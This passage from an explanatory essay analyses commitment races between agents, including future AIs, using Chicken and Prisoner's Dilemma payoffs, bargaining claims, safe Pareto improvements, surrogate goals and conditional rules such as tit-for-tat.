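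Whether a driver should adopt this policy depends on the opponents she expects. Some commit only because they foresee that she will swerve. If they foresee resistance instead, they wait, and her payoff rises from 0 to 1. Others commit without predicting what she will do, and resisting them lowers her payoff by 1.54. She therefore gains from the policy only if opponents of the first kind make up more than 20/33 (about 61%) of those who would commit against a driver who always swerves.

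This supports Soto's reply to Yudkowsky that the trade-off depends on the agents' priors. Two capable agents with different estimates of that percentage will choose different policies. An agent that tries to improve its estimate may learn of the commitments it didn't want to be influenced by. Soto also points out that an opponent can use Yudkowsky's method against an agent by finding out what the agent considers fair and punishing it for departing from the opponent's own standard. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid such contests, but Soto sees no convincing reason to think that most of them will share the beliefs this requires.

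Yudkowsky also denies that an updateless agent has any reason to fear information, because it can always adopt a policy of acting as though it had learned nothing. With that option, information can't leave the agent worse off, as judged by its early beliefs, unless others punish it merely for having learned something. Soto accepts this but replies that the agent still has to decide which information may affect its actions. If it decides early, it may decide badly, and if it decides after seeing the information, the information has already influenced it.

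### Looking away until committed

An agent in a commitment race can refuse to learn what others have committed to, or it can bind itself first and then look. Both options appear in the story of Odysseus and the Sirens, which *Precommitments* (2026) retells. The Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths, so the crew put wax in their ears to block it out. Odysseus has the crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the song but can't act on it.

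If neither driver ever looks, committing early doesn't influence the other driver. They are then playing ordinary Chicken, and each averages 5/6 in the symmetric equilibrium. They do as well as they would with one chance to commit in view of each other, and much better than with ten.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid simulating the other side until it has made a binding commitment. On this view there is no great hurry, because the ASI can think about fairness for as long as it likes before it commits and runs the simulation, unless it uses so much computing power that others can no longer simulate it.

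The agents still have to choose compatible commitments. The post describes two sides that each claim a share of a pie without seeing the other's claim. A side that claims c% allows the other 100 − c. It destroys anything the other takes beyond that, plus another half a point for each point its own final share falls below c. If both sides claim c, and c is between 50 and 66⅔, each ends up with 200 − 3c. The post works through the 51% case, and the other rows follow from the same rule.

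| Each side claims | Each side ends up with | Destroyed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 66⅔% | 0% | 100% |

The extra half point makes it risky to claim too much. Without it, a side could claim 70% in the hope that the other claims only 30%. If the other claimed 51% instead, the greedy side would still get 49%, as much as it could have got with a modest claim.

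Four days after publishing the post, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could make an exception and yield to opponents who committed before they knew of the exception. This seems harmless, since the exception can't have encouraged those opponents to commit. But if agents reason this way, an opponent that commits without thinking wins after all. The author had also become less sure that agents could avoid accidentally imagining each other accurately. This leaves the more modest claim that graded punishment stops a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

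A commenter defended punishing even opponents that can no longer change their minds, because someone may have decided to make them that way. If most such opponents were made that way deliberately, refusing them all discourages others from making them. As in the 61% calculation, this depends on how many opponents respond to incentives.

### Early commitments that both sides want

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each may prefer an unconditional demand to one it promises to withdraw if the two demands turn out to be incompatible, because that promise would give the other AI a reason to demand more.

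A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. For example, the agents could keep their original demands but agree to a less destructive form of conflict if the demands clash. In the game about when to commit, suppose such an agreement reduces the loss in a crash from 10 to 1.

| Loss from a crash | Chance that each driver commits early | Chance of a crash | Average payoff |
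|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/6 | 1/36 | 0.83 |
| 1, and the drivers commit as often as before | 1/6 | 1/36 | 1.08 |
| 1, and the drivers adjust to the lower risk | 2/3 | 4/9 | 0.33 |

The agreement helps only if it doesn't make the drivers more aggressive. DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to take part only if doing so doesn't raise the other side's demands.

The order of commitments matters. One type of safe Pareto improvement uses a surrogate goal, a new goal that an agent gives its successor so that others will threaten that goal instead of the original one. DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. A successor that already has the surrogate goal has something to lose from threats against that goal, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If the agent sets the demands before adopting the surrogate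 goal, it can raise them knowing that the threats won't affect what it cares about.

Shared ignorance is another reason to commit early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while both are uncertain about the future. Suppose further thought would reveal which driver has the upper hand in Chicken. Before finding out, both might agree to a coin toss worth 1.5 to each, which the stronger driver would refuse afterwards. The drivers gain by committing early together, and neither has to commit before the other.

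### Fixing the rule early and the act late

Viewing deliberation as a repeated game suggests another way to reconcile early and late decisions. An agent can adopt a conditional strategy such as tit-for-tat early and let its final act depend on what the other player decides later.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row gives Column a reason to cooperate by committing to copy Column's decision, and both get 3. They also get 3 if both commit to this rule at the same moment, provided both start by cooperating. With this rule, neither player gains by committing first.

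Chicken is less forgiving. The table compares four rules that Row might fix early.

| Row's rule | Result if Column sees the rule and replies as well as it can | Result if Column has already committed to going straight |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Always go straight | 3, 0 | −10, −10 |
| Copy Column | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| Swerve if Column does, otherwise go straight with a probability just above 2/13 | 1, 1 | about −1.54, 1 |

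The rule in the last row is a milder form of tit-for-tat that uses Yudkowsky's method. It deters Column as effectively as strict copying, but Row loses far less against an opponent that committed without looking.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg, 2025) studies another kind of early commitment that leaves the final action open. The players commit to what they will do in the original game after each possible outcome of a token game, whose outcomes have no value in themselves. They then play the token game before playing the original one.

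A conditional rule needs information to act on. A player that copies its opponent and acts at stage 3 can lose to one that thinks until stage 10. Row should therefore fix her rule early but keep computing, as policy selection allows. At least one player also needs a way to keep the two from waiting for each other forever, such as the small probability with which Oesterheld's program cooperates outright.

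The players can also race to set the terms of cooperation. If Row commits to equal treatment and Column commits to a schedule that favours itself, cooperation breaks down, as in the earlier example.

Simple rules have an advantage here because an agent can choose to copy its opponent without knowing much about it, and the opponent can recognise the rule without much thought. This partly answers Demski's worry that early choosers face a harder decision with poorer beliefs. Simplicity helps less when the players' positions differ, because an agent choosing early is unlikely to know enough to work out fair terms.
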